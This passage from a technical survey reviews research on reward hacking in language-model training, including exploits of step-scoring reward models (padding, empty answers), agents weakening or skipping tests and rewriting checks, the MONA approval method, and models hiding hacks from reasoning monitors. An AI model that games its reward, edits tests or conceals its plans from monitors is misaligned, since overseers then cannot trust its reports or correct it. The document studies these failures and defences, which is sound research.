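| One empty step at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a sum, the hack beats the honest repair once it includes four trivial steps. The mean takes more padding to beat, but fifteen trivial steps dilute the bad one enough. Padding doesn't raise the minimum, and it lowers the product. But the minimum, product and mean all give the highest score to an attempt with a single empty step, such as a sentence announcing that work is about to begin, because that step contains no mistakes.

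Subtracting a penalty for each step doesn't solve the problem. With a penalty of 0.95 per step, the honest repair scores −0.20 in total and the hack with ten trivial steps scores −0.75, which is the right order, but the empty attempt scores 0 and ranks above both. All these rules score only the steps an agent has taken, so they cannot penalise the agent for leaving out the step that mattered.

### Summed and minimum credit in real training runs

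In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared summed and minimum credit directly. They first trained a step model on PRM800K, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. When the step model chose among 1,024 finished answers to each MATH problem, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer.

They then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using step scores, verified final answers or a mixture of the two. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps receive no credit.

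With summed credit, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 parameter updates. By update 80, its average score on five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With minimum credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved version matched a model trained on verified answers, with both averaging 48.3 across the five benchmarks. The paper gives 49.3 for the step-scored model, which does not match the five scores it lists. Training with step scores also reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates as training on verified answers.

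The collapse under summed credit came from the summing, not from bad scoring by the step model. In one recorded attempt, the policy spent three steps thinking about its approach and six on a calculation that contained errors, and the step model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. But summing gave the three thinking steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps negative credit. Training therefore made thinking more likely and calculating less likely, until the policy only thought and never solved anything. Minimum credit lowered the probability of all nine steps, and lowered that of the first wrong step the most.

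Another exploit came from a small technical choice, comparing each step with the average step score of other attempts. This penalised attempts with many steps more than attempts with few, so the policy learned to write its entire answer as one very long step.

Minimum credit only delayed the hacking. Around update 270, verified accuracy fell sharply while the step scores rose, and the same happened in every run that used step scores alone. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to leave the answer empty. The step model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a polite remark cannot depend on whether anything follows it. The good benchmark results come from versions saved before accuracy fell, which Cheng and colleagues could identify because they had the true answers.

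Supplying verified answers for one problem in ten prevented the failure and produced the highest average, 53.3. That average depends heavily on one contest, AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% using step scores alone. The mixture did slightly worse on two of the other four benchmarks.

The mixture could also fail. In a run that doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed within five updates, after the program that checks final answers had accepted some long, repetitive answers. Cheng and colleagues tried counting highly repetitive answers as wrong, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that their measure of repetition did not detect.

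A policy can learn to give the empty answer much faster. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, using only step scores as the reward. With a Qwen step model and the minimum rule, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

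One step model, from the company Skywork, estimates the chance of eventual success. When a policy was trained with it, the reward passed 0.8 but accuracy never rose above about 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers reworded its answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. It had been 0.246 before training, so 43% of the gain depended on style.

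Tests on existing solutions had not revealed this weakness. In those tests, rewording changed the scores of both companies' step models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Qwen's model had also resisted a direct search for strings of text that would inflate its scores, yet it was the one that the policy learned to exploit completely during training. However, the conditions strongly favoured hacking, because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost no AIME problems honestly.

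### Exploits against a step model that writes out its reasons

A step model that reads the finished solution before judging it should not reward an answer that consists of "Thank you." In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to work this way, writing a short assessment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. To produce the training labels, another model checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. They then used the step model to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 problems, with several reward formulas.

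The simplest formula gave a reward of 1 if the verdict was positive and 0 otherwise. Within 50 to 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy on contest problems dropped almost to zero. The policy had learned to fail at the problem and then append an easier one that it could solve. For example, when asked how many minutes a walk takes, it answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204, then multiplied a pair of numbers by −1/2 and received the full reward. The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

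Another formula gave partial credit for correct steps:

reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where k of the n steps are correct and y is the verdict, 1 or 0. The policy responded with padding. A problem that took it 19 steps at update 80 took 39 steps at update 270, and one of the new steps said only that it needed to understand the problem.

Padding a solution with extra steps raises its score only slightly, but GRPO, which the researchers used for training, can magnify the gain. A failed solution with one wrong step scores 0.4 × 18/19 = 0.379 with 19 steps and 0.4 × 38/39 = 0.390 with 39. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. If all 16 attempts at a problem receive the same verdict, only differences of about a hundredth remain, and the division scales them up to the same spread as any other group's scores.

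Dividing by the number of steps had the opposite effect. In a formula taken from earlier work, each step earned +1 or −1 divided by the total number of steps, so a correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1. The policy learned to put the whole solution into a single step, which could earn 1. The step model usually marked the opening of that step as correct, so the policy received the reward.

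With the format rules in place, the policy trained on the 0-or-1 verdict averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on verified answers. This is strong evidence that a learned judge can guide training, but weaker evidence for step scores, because the verdict is a single score for the whole solution. A variant that used the step judgements to withhold undeserved credit scored about three points higher on three of the benchmarks, but it also produced longer and longer solutions unless there was a penalty on the number of steps.

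Models that are learning to judge answers can also reach the right choice through flawed reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and name the better one. A guess is right half the time, and in their tests 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. They therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled a human expert's.

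At first the researchers measured the critique's resemblance to the human's by the share of the human's points it covered, and the model listed as many criticisms as it could. They switched to a measure that also penalised superfluous points. In longer runs the model then repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its choices got worse. The researchers changed the judge's instructions so that it checks for repetition first.

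Format rules, step penalties and repetition checks each work against the exploit that prompted them. In each case, the researchers found the exploit because they could compare the process reward with correct answers. A developer who relies on step scores because there is no reliable outcome measure would have had much less evidence for detecting the exploit.

### An agent that failed more as its score rose

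Agents differ from solvers of mathematics problems because their actions have effects that they cannot fully predict. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, studied agents in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. An agent has up to 30 actions to finish a task. The method, AgentPRM, labels an action by averaging the results of all recorded attempts that took it in the same situation:

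Q̂(s, a) = average final result of the attempts that took action a in situation s

A step model learns to predict these averages, and the agent trains to choose actions with high predicted values. A penalty keeps the agent close to its previous version, because the step model was trained only on that version's behaviour.

Choudhury trained a step model on 10,000 attempts and tracked both its scores and the agent's real success rate. After 400 updates, the success rate began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the scores on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several step models on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose together.

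Retraining the step model after each round of agent training worked better. The updated agent's new attempts supplied the labels for each new model, and over three rounds the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. A new step model can correct the old one's errors because the game accurately reports whether the mug is in the cabinet. If the agent could exploit that report, as with `verify`, each retrained model would predict more accurately how much reward the hack earns.

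Results from a different method with the same name, *AgentPRM* (2025), also suggest that better design is a partial remedy. This method trains its step model to estimate both how much progress each action makes and the chance of eventual success. In reinforcement training on two simulated environments, it gave steadier improvement than other reward models, some of which made training unstable.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

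DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the developer then has to keep retraining it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with fixed rules that check the final answer and its format.

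According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training on a reward model for helpfulness also led to reward hacking and could make the policy worse at complex reasoning.

The exploits against ScalePRM support the complaint about defining steps. A policy that decides where its own steps begin and end can split 19 steps into 39, or merge ten into one. This is less of a problem for agents, because each tool call is a natural unit that the surrounding software records, though an agent can still make pointless calls. Free-form reasoning steps are harder to judge, and penalising them has side effects, which are covered under "Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning".

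"Inevitably" is too strong as a general claim, though it fits the runs that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, all of which ended in hacking. Their mixture with 10% verified answers trained stably at its normal weighting, and Choudhury's retraining raised success three times in a row. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a step model trained without any human labels was hacked less often and less severely than one trained on PRM800K's labels, although some hacking remained. DeepSeek's fixed rules did not prevent reward hacking either. Thaman found that R1-Zero, which was trained with those rules, cheated far more often than its sibling model.

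### Keeping the verified answer in charge

If step scores need verified answers to keep them accurate, a developer can give the answers priority. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trains on verified answers whenever some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, because GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from the reward. With a policy of 1.5 billion parameters, this method scored 27.7% on AMC problems, compared with 15.1% for verified answers alone and 3.6% for step scores alone. With 7 billion parameters, step scores alone did much less damage, at 41.0% against 42.2%.

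On problems that were very hard for the smaller models, Agrawal and colleagues checked the results with a second step model that was not used in training. The policy trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 on the step model used in its training but 0.03 on the second. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its score depended much less on which model assigned it. However, both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so it is unclear whether the better-looking reasoning was useful. VeriGate also sums the scores of later steps, so a padded attempt can still earn more credit than a concise one when both fail.

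Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, offer a guarantee instead. They treat step scores as reward shaping, which means adding a bonus F to the true reward R to make learning faster. If the bonuses in every complete attempt add up to the same total, they cannot change which attempts score highest. The simplest way to arrange this is to subtract the attempt's own average from each step score:

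F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄

The corrected scores then always add up to zero. The next table applies this to the earlier attempts, assuming the final test is secure and gives a reward of 1 only for a working repair.

| Attempt | Corrected step scores | Verified reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: four steps at 0.9 | 0 for each step | 1 | 1 |
| Ten trivial steps, one bad step | +0.068 for each trivial step, −0.682 for the bad one | 0 | 0 |
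| One empty step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Padding and empty answers no longer raise the score, and the bad step still receives the penalty within its own attempt. A second method lowers the score of a wrong attempt only when it would otherwise score higher than the right ones, and raises the score of a right attempt only when it would otherwise score too low.

To show that the danger is real, Forbes and colleagues took about 84,000 recorded attempts at 5,750 questions and added each attempt's step labels to its answer reward. Attempts that were wrong but had the highest total for their question made up 3.2% of the data. Another 44.8% were correct but did not have the highest total. The second figure overstates the problem because it includes correct attempts that scored below only longer correct ones. Both methods reduced both figures to zero. Subtraction was bound to do this because it makes each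 attempt's total equal its verified reward. They did not train a policy, so the results confirm the algebra but do not show how well a model learns from the corrected scores.

The guarantee holds only if later steps count as much as earlier ones, attempts run to completion, and a program can verify the result. The second method also assumes that what follows a step depends only on what the model wrote, which is true of a written solution but not of an agent whose commands return output from a changing system. The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy. A real training run stops long before finding that policy, so the step scores still influence what the model learns, most of all on problems it never solves.

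The guarantee has a serious drawback for defending against reward hacking, because it prevents step scores from outweighing the outcome reward. In the original invoice program, rewriting `verify` and repairing the discount both total exactly 1 after the correction, however badly the step model rates the rewriting. Shaping protects a reliable outcome reward from unreliable step scores, but a developer facing this hack has an unreliable outcome reward and needs step scores that can outweigh it. Such scores can change which policy is best, and so can their errors. One alternative is to stop rewarding the outcome and reward only steps that an overseer approves in advance.

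## Rewarding steps by foresight instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train an agent using approval given in advance. An overseer, either a person or a model, scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out. Each action is credited with its own score and nothing that comes later, so a good result earns a reward only for the step that produces it. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Because the training is short-sighted, any foresight it teaches the agent has to come from the overseer.

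### The two objectives

At step i, the agent is in situation sᵢ and takes action aᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(T−i) · r(s_T, a_T)]

MONA favours the action that maximises

r^I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r^A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

In the first formula, r is the reward for one step, T is the last step, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. In the second, r^I is the immediate reward for the step, and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. MONA has no term for later steps.

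The approval must not depend on what the action actually leads to. This rules out the automatic step labels described in the previous section, because they come from final results.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to influence situations or rewards after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look better than it is.

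### Weakening the tests in two steps

Suppose the agent repairing the invoice program can either try to correct the calculation, which works 30% of the time, or replace the three failing tests with easier ones. In the next step it runs the tests and earns a reward of 1 if they all pass. The overseer does not suspect cheating but thinks new tests are slightly less useful than a correction.

| Edit | Approval | Average reward in the next step | Credit in ordinary training (γ = 1) | Credit in MONA |
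|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the calculation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Replace the failing tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training reinforces replacing the tests. To prevent that, the overseer would have to score that edit more than 0.7 below the other, which is unlikely unless the overseer recognises the cheat. With MONA, scoring it lower by any amount is enough. The agent still earns 1 for running the weakened tests, but that reward reinforces only the decision to run them.

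The overseer therefore doesn't have to detect the hack. David Lindner, one of the method's designers, says in an interview (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*) that he expects the steps that set up a hack to look odd to a person and so score a little lower than honest ones.

This protection depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If a single step covered both the edit and the test run, the reward for passing would arrive within that step, and training would again reinforce weakening the tests.

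### Three environments where ordinary training cheats

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether later rewards were credited to earlier steps. In the first two environments, the agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and each task had two steps.

In the coding environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem described in words, then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to write incorrect solutions to leave room for improvement during training.

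After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Across ten runs per method, the ordinary agents earned more reward than the MONA agents but did worse on separate, thorough tests.

The trivial tests were correct, so a strict grader would have given them full marks. When Filan asked why MONA still avoided them, Lindner said the main reason was probably that the grader also gave higher marks to comprehensive tests, although it was instructed to judge only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner considers the grader a fair model of a person who cannot judge tests well but finds ten copies of one test strange. Even so, the result depended on an overseer with at least a vague preference for good tests.

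In the loan environment, the agent reviewed invented applications. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality. The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor deducted up to 1 point for allusions to nationality. The agent then decided from the summary alone, earning 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. The best possible average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

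The MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored well above that, although their monitor penalties stayed below 0.002. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of their summaries. The summary for a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses presented her very low debt-to-income ratio as a strength. The summary for an otherwise identical English applicant included a warning that she had very little disposable income.

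The penalty may not be what taught the agents to hide nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agents still conveyed it through tone. The researchers suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the attempt ended when the camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the original team's published data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

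The overseer in the grid was unrealistically good, because its approval came from a policy that had already solved the task in the intended way. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and let the agent optimise reward over a horizon of several steps instead of one. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and longer horizons made hacking more likely. Even with large errors, at least one horizon length gave good performance without hacking.

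Another grid experiment started from a policy that always hacked, and training with MONA removed the hack. This is good evidence that the method removes the incentive to hack, because failure to discover the hack can't explain the result when the policy was already using it.

Results from another language-model environment were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents did try to collude, for example by signalling how much they could pay with a very low opening bid, but they settled into the same competitive bidding as agents trained with MONA. The positive results with language models therefore come from two short tasks that the researchers designed to make hacking easy to observe.

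### Hacks that survive

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits in one step. In the coding environment, agents sometimes hardcoded the answers, with a separate branch for each test input. The researchers suppressed this with the penalty on long code. The same penalty probably pushed the ordinary agent towards trivial tests, because code that sorts a list is eight characters longer than code that returns it unchanged, and so scores 0.016 points lower.

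In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single-step hacks are the easier problem, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and can do less damage. This is plausible if steps are small, and the paper advises keeping them well below the size at which one action could do unacceptable harm. In a version of the grid where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons were safe when the hack needed more boxes. But a developer doesn't know in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes.

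An overseer can also approve a plan that they misunderstand. Filan relays an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020, before MONA existed. People decide whether to approve an action by imagining where it leads, and an agent can benefit from their mistakes. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The reader approves because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that it will turn into propaganda for AI. The agent then follows a harmful long-term plan even though each step earned only immediate approval. In the repair example, an agent could persuade the overseer that the three failing tests are out of date. This could raise the approval for replacing them from 0.5 to 0.7, and MONA would then reinforce the hack. The section "People reviewing logs, with and without AI help" discusses how often people make such mistakes.

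MONA also does not rule out plans that training did not teach. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that a capable agent might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits its later steps to pursuing them, even though MONA does not reward it for doing so.

### Why results must stay out of the approval

Combining step approval with a reward for results restores the incentive to hack over several steps. The ordinary agents in the three environments were trained on this combination. Removing the final reward is not enough if training still credits earlier steps for the approval given to later ones, because an agent can then use early steps to set up high approval later.

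Results can also affect training through the approval itself. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and using the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision, and nationality again influenced the outcome.

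A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice that the summaries contain hidden clues to nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. For most purposes, Farquhar and colleagues prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without observing what the agent does next.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends nearly the opposite. It studies chatbots that advise customers. Developers usually ask users to rate these chatbots straight after the conversation, when the rating depends on what users expect to happen, so training can reward the chatbot for creating false expectations. In *RLHS*, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the user's decision before giving a rating.

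The two proposals are based on different assumptions about whether the evaluator's forecast or the observed result is easier to corrupt. A customer can usually tell whether a product has the promised feature, so waiting for the result makes sense in that case. In the repair example, the observed result is a passing test suite that the agent may have weakened, so judging in advance is safer.

### Can approval compete with outcome rewards?

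MONA cannot easily teach a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves in advance would probably have discouraged it.

The agent can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is exactly the future reward that an expert π would average after it, written V_π(s′) for the next situation s′. MONA then chooses the action that maximises

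r^I(s, a) + E[V_π(s′)]

The agent can always choose the expert's own action, which gives the expert's usual result, V_π(s), so it does at least as well as the expert from every situation. Choosing actions this way amounts to one round of improvement on the expert. Ordinary training can repeat such rounds and move much further from what the expert would do, which makes the agent more capable if the reward is accurate but more dangerous if it isn't.

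Critics argue that training on approval alone mostly teaches the agent to imitate its overseer and will do worse than outcome rewards on benchmarks. Defenders reply that judging a step is often easier than thinking of it, so an agent can learn steps that the overseer approves of but would not have found. In the comments under the blog post, the authors point out that true performance rose in both language-model environments, even though the same Gemini model served as agent and overseer. This is some evidence that the agent did more than imitate. But in both environments the second of the two steps also earned a reward for its actual result, and the coding agent was initially told to do badly. In a task of a hundred steps, almost all the guidance would have to come from the overseer.

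Overseeing every step could also take a lot of compute. One commenter described a computer-using agent whose actions are about 10 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). If models spent 10,000 tokens debating each action, judging would take a thousand times as much text as acting. Someone replied suggesting a single overseer without debate, and steps of perhaps 100 actions. Longer steps reduce the compute needed for oversight but leave more room for hacks within one step.

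The same commenter asked why companies had not already adopted the method if it worked. Shah replied that no laboratory is efficient enough to have found every useful idea. He added that there was little reason to use MONA while serious reward hacking was still rare, because it often lowers the measured reward. The paper also advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. Shah's point about rarity is weaker now that agents have broken into another company's servers to look for test answers.

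Heath's 2026 extension replaced the grid's ideal overseer with simple learned models that estimated whether an action was part of intended behaviour or a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at most tasks has little opportunity to hack, so this one may have avoided hacking mainly because it was incompetent.

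## Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

MONA's overseer scores an agent's actions. Most agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can score that text too. The text often describes a hack openly, so a developer might penalise these descriptions as a simple way to discourage hacking. In several training runs, however, the penalty removed the descriptions faster than the hacks. Researchers call the result obfuscated reasoning, which is written reasoning that no longer reveals a hack the model still carries out.

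### Why written reasoning reveals hacks

In March 2025, a team at OpenAI explained why a model would write down a plan to cheat. As Baker, Huizinga and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a language model first learns from human text, so the reasoning that helps it most is likely to resemble what a person would write. Each sentence also changes the probability of what comes next. Suppose the model writes that a task seems hard and that it will try to skip some tests. Code that skips tests is now the more natural continuation:

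p(hack | reasoning) > p(genuine fix | reasoning)

Writing the plan makes the hack more likely, so training that rewards the hack also reinforces the plan.

The argument is strongest for hacks that the model has to work out in writing, because a hack that needs no planning may leave no trace in the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes it a condition of monitoring that whenever a model carries out a bad action that requires reasoning, the incriminating reasoning appears in a form that a monitor can read.

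Even necessary reasoning can fail to reveal a hack. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of necessity and demonstrates monitoring failures at the lowest three. In the invoice program, for example, an agent that wants to hardcode three answers may need its reasoning to calculate them, but a page of correct discount calculations looks like honest work.

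### What OpenAI's monitor caught

Baker and colleagues monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced model while it trained. Its task was to add features to code repositories so that all unit tests passed. An older and weaker model, GPT-4o, read the attempts and looked for skipped tests or missing functionality. GPT-4o found the real case behind the invoice example, in which the agent planned to make `verify` always return true.

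During the run, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One called `exit(0)` to end the program before all the tests had run. The other raised a SkipTest exception, which makes the testing software skip a test. A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the researchers could calculate the monitor's recall, the share of hacks it flagged.

| What the monitor read | Recall, exit(0) | Recall, SkipTest | Recall, both | Precision |
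|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Access to the reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. Precision is the share of flags that matched one of the two hacks. It understates the monitor's accuracy because some of the other flags were correct too. In one case the agent decompiled leftover files to recover the reference solution, and in another it wrote its own version of a software library to overwrite the library's checking functions. Nobody knows how many of these rarer hacks the monitor missed. (Monitors' accuracy on finished records comes under "People reviewing logs, with and without AI help".)

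The monitor's verdicts did not affect the reward in this run. The researchers used them to find bugs in the environments. Each of the two widespread hacks quickly became less frequent when the researchers fixed the bug that allowed it.

### Putting the monitor in the reward

Baker and colleagues next trained a less advanced agent in similar environments. It could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if it passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This measure misses hardcoding, but inspection suggested that editing the tests was the hack the agent learned most easily. GPT-4o was again the monitor, this time reading only the reasoning.

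One agent earned its reward by passing the tests. It cheated increasingly often as training went on, and did so openly, so by the halfway point the monitor flagged almost every cheating attempt. A second agent earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no flag. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In a typical attempt, the second agent considered a few strategies, named some files to inspect, and then edited a test to make it pass trivially.

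The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, letting each agent write up to 32 solutions until one passed. Early in training, the penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalised agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalised agent's accepted solutions, while it stayed low among the other agent's. The researchers could see this change because they measured cheating separately. A developer relying only on the monitor would have seen its flags disappear and might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

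Hiding was easy in this experiment because the monitor could not see the agent's actions and editing a test takes little planning. Baker and colleagues accept that complex hacks may be much harder to carry out without revealing them, though they expect stronger models to need less written reasoning for the same task. The experiment provides clear evidence that a penalty can lead a model to hide its hacks, but it does not establish how many would go undetected by a monitor that reads the whole trajectory.

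A penalty on reasoning is a kind of step supervision. OpenAI argued in 2023 that step supervision was safer because it reinforces reasoning that people approve of. That argument depends on the approved reasoning determining what the model does next, and in this experiment the penalty weakened that link.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

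If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to about 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to about 80. Anyone judging by vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. But the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have kept much of its value.

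Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. However, this compares only two runs, and they were not designed as an experiment.

### When the rewards conflict

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, a 2026 paper by Max Kaufmann and colleagues, offers a way to predict which rewards on reasoning are dangerous, based on whether they agree with the reward on the outcome, are unrelated to it, or conflict with it. As Zhou and Tao summarise it in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), conflicting rewards can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it.

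In the invoice example, a reward for calculating the discounts correctly in writing would agree with a reward for a correct repair, because the same reasoning helps to earn both. A reward for writing in English would be unrelated, since an agent can satisfy it whether or not it cheats. A penalty for planning to rewrite `verify` conflicts with a reward that the agent can earn by rewriting it. With a penalty of 1 and an honest success rate of 30%, the average rewards are:

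| Behaviour | Test reward | Reasoning penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries an honest repair | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Plans in writing to rewrite verify, then does so | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rewrites verify without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent could not edit `verify`, the hack would earn no reward, and the same penalty would not conflict with the outcome reward. Whether a penalty is safe therefore depends on whether the outcome reward has a loophole, which the developer usually doesn't know.

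In their own experiments, Zhou and Tao tested a less direct penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems with one visible test, which the model could pass by hardcoding the expected answer. Because a model that hardcodes can settle on its answer immediately, they cut the model's reasoning off at several points, had it answer from there, and penalised attempts in which these early answers matched the final one.

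They ran the training three times, changing only the random seed. All three runs ended with a median penalised score of zero, but the share of attempts that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one was 16% in one run, 88% in another and 94% in the third. The agents had learned to fill the start of their reasoning with generic planning, so the hardcoded answer appeared only after the early cut-offs.

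The monitor was mediocre to begin with. Given one hack and one other attempt, it scored the hack higher about 75% of the time. The settings also let the model move far from its starting point. A stronger monitor or tighter limits on that movement might have prevented the worst outcomes, but a developer could not have identified from the median score which of the three runs had gone wrong.

### Hidden hacks without a penalty

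A model's reasoning can become less revealing even if no reward or penalty applies to it directly. The training rule given at the start multiplies every action in an attempt by the same factor, (R − b), and the words of the reasoning count as actions. If an honest-sounding plan comes before a rewarded hack, training reinforces both.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested this with rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded only answers that exceeded it. Another asked the model to compare two answers that people had rated equally, and rewarded it for preferring the one by Google's Gemini. The third asked for code that passed all the tests, but rewarded only code that passed at least one and failed at least one. They trained three models on each task, with rewards based only on the output.

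The trained models exceeded the word limit every time, favoured Gemini in 93–100% of comparisons, and wrote suitably faulty code in 59–67% of attempts. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. On the length task, the models wrote up to three times the word limit after reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped when the reasoning contained a clue, such as a draft of the faulty code. It did not help on the comparison task, where the models rarely mentioned their bias.

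These rewards are more extreme than an ordinary loophole because they always favour disobedience, and exceeding a word limit takes no planning. But the contradiction between instructions and reward was not essential, since average monitorability did not improve when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions.

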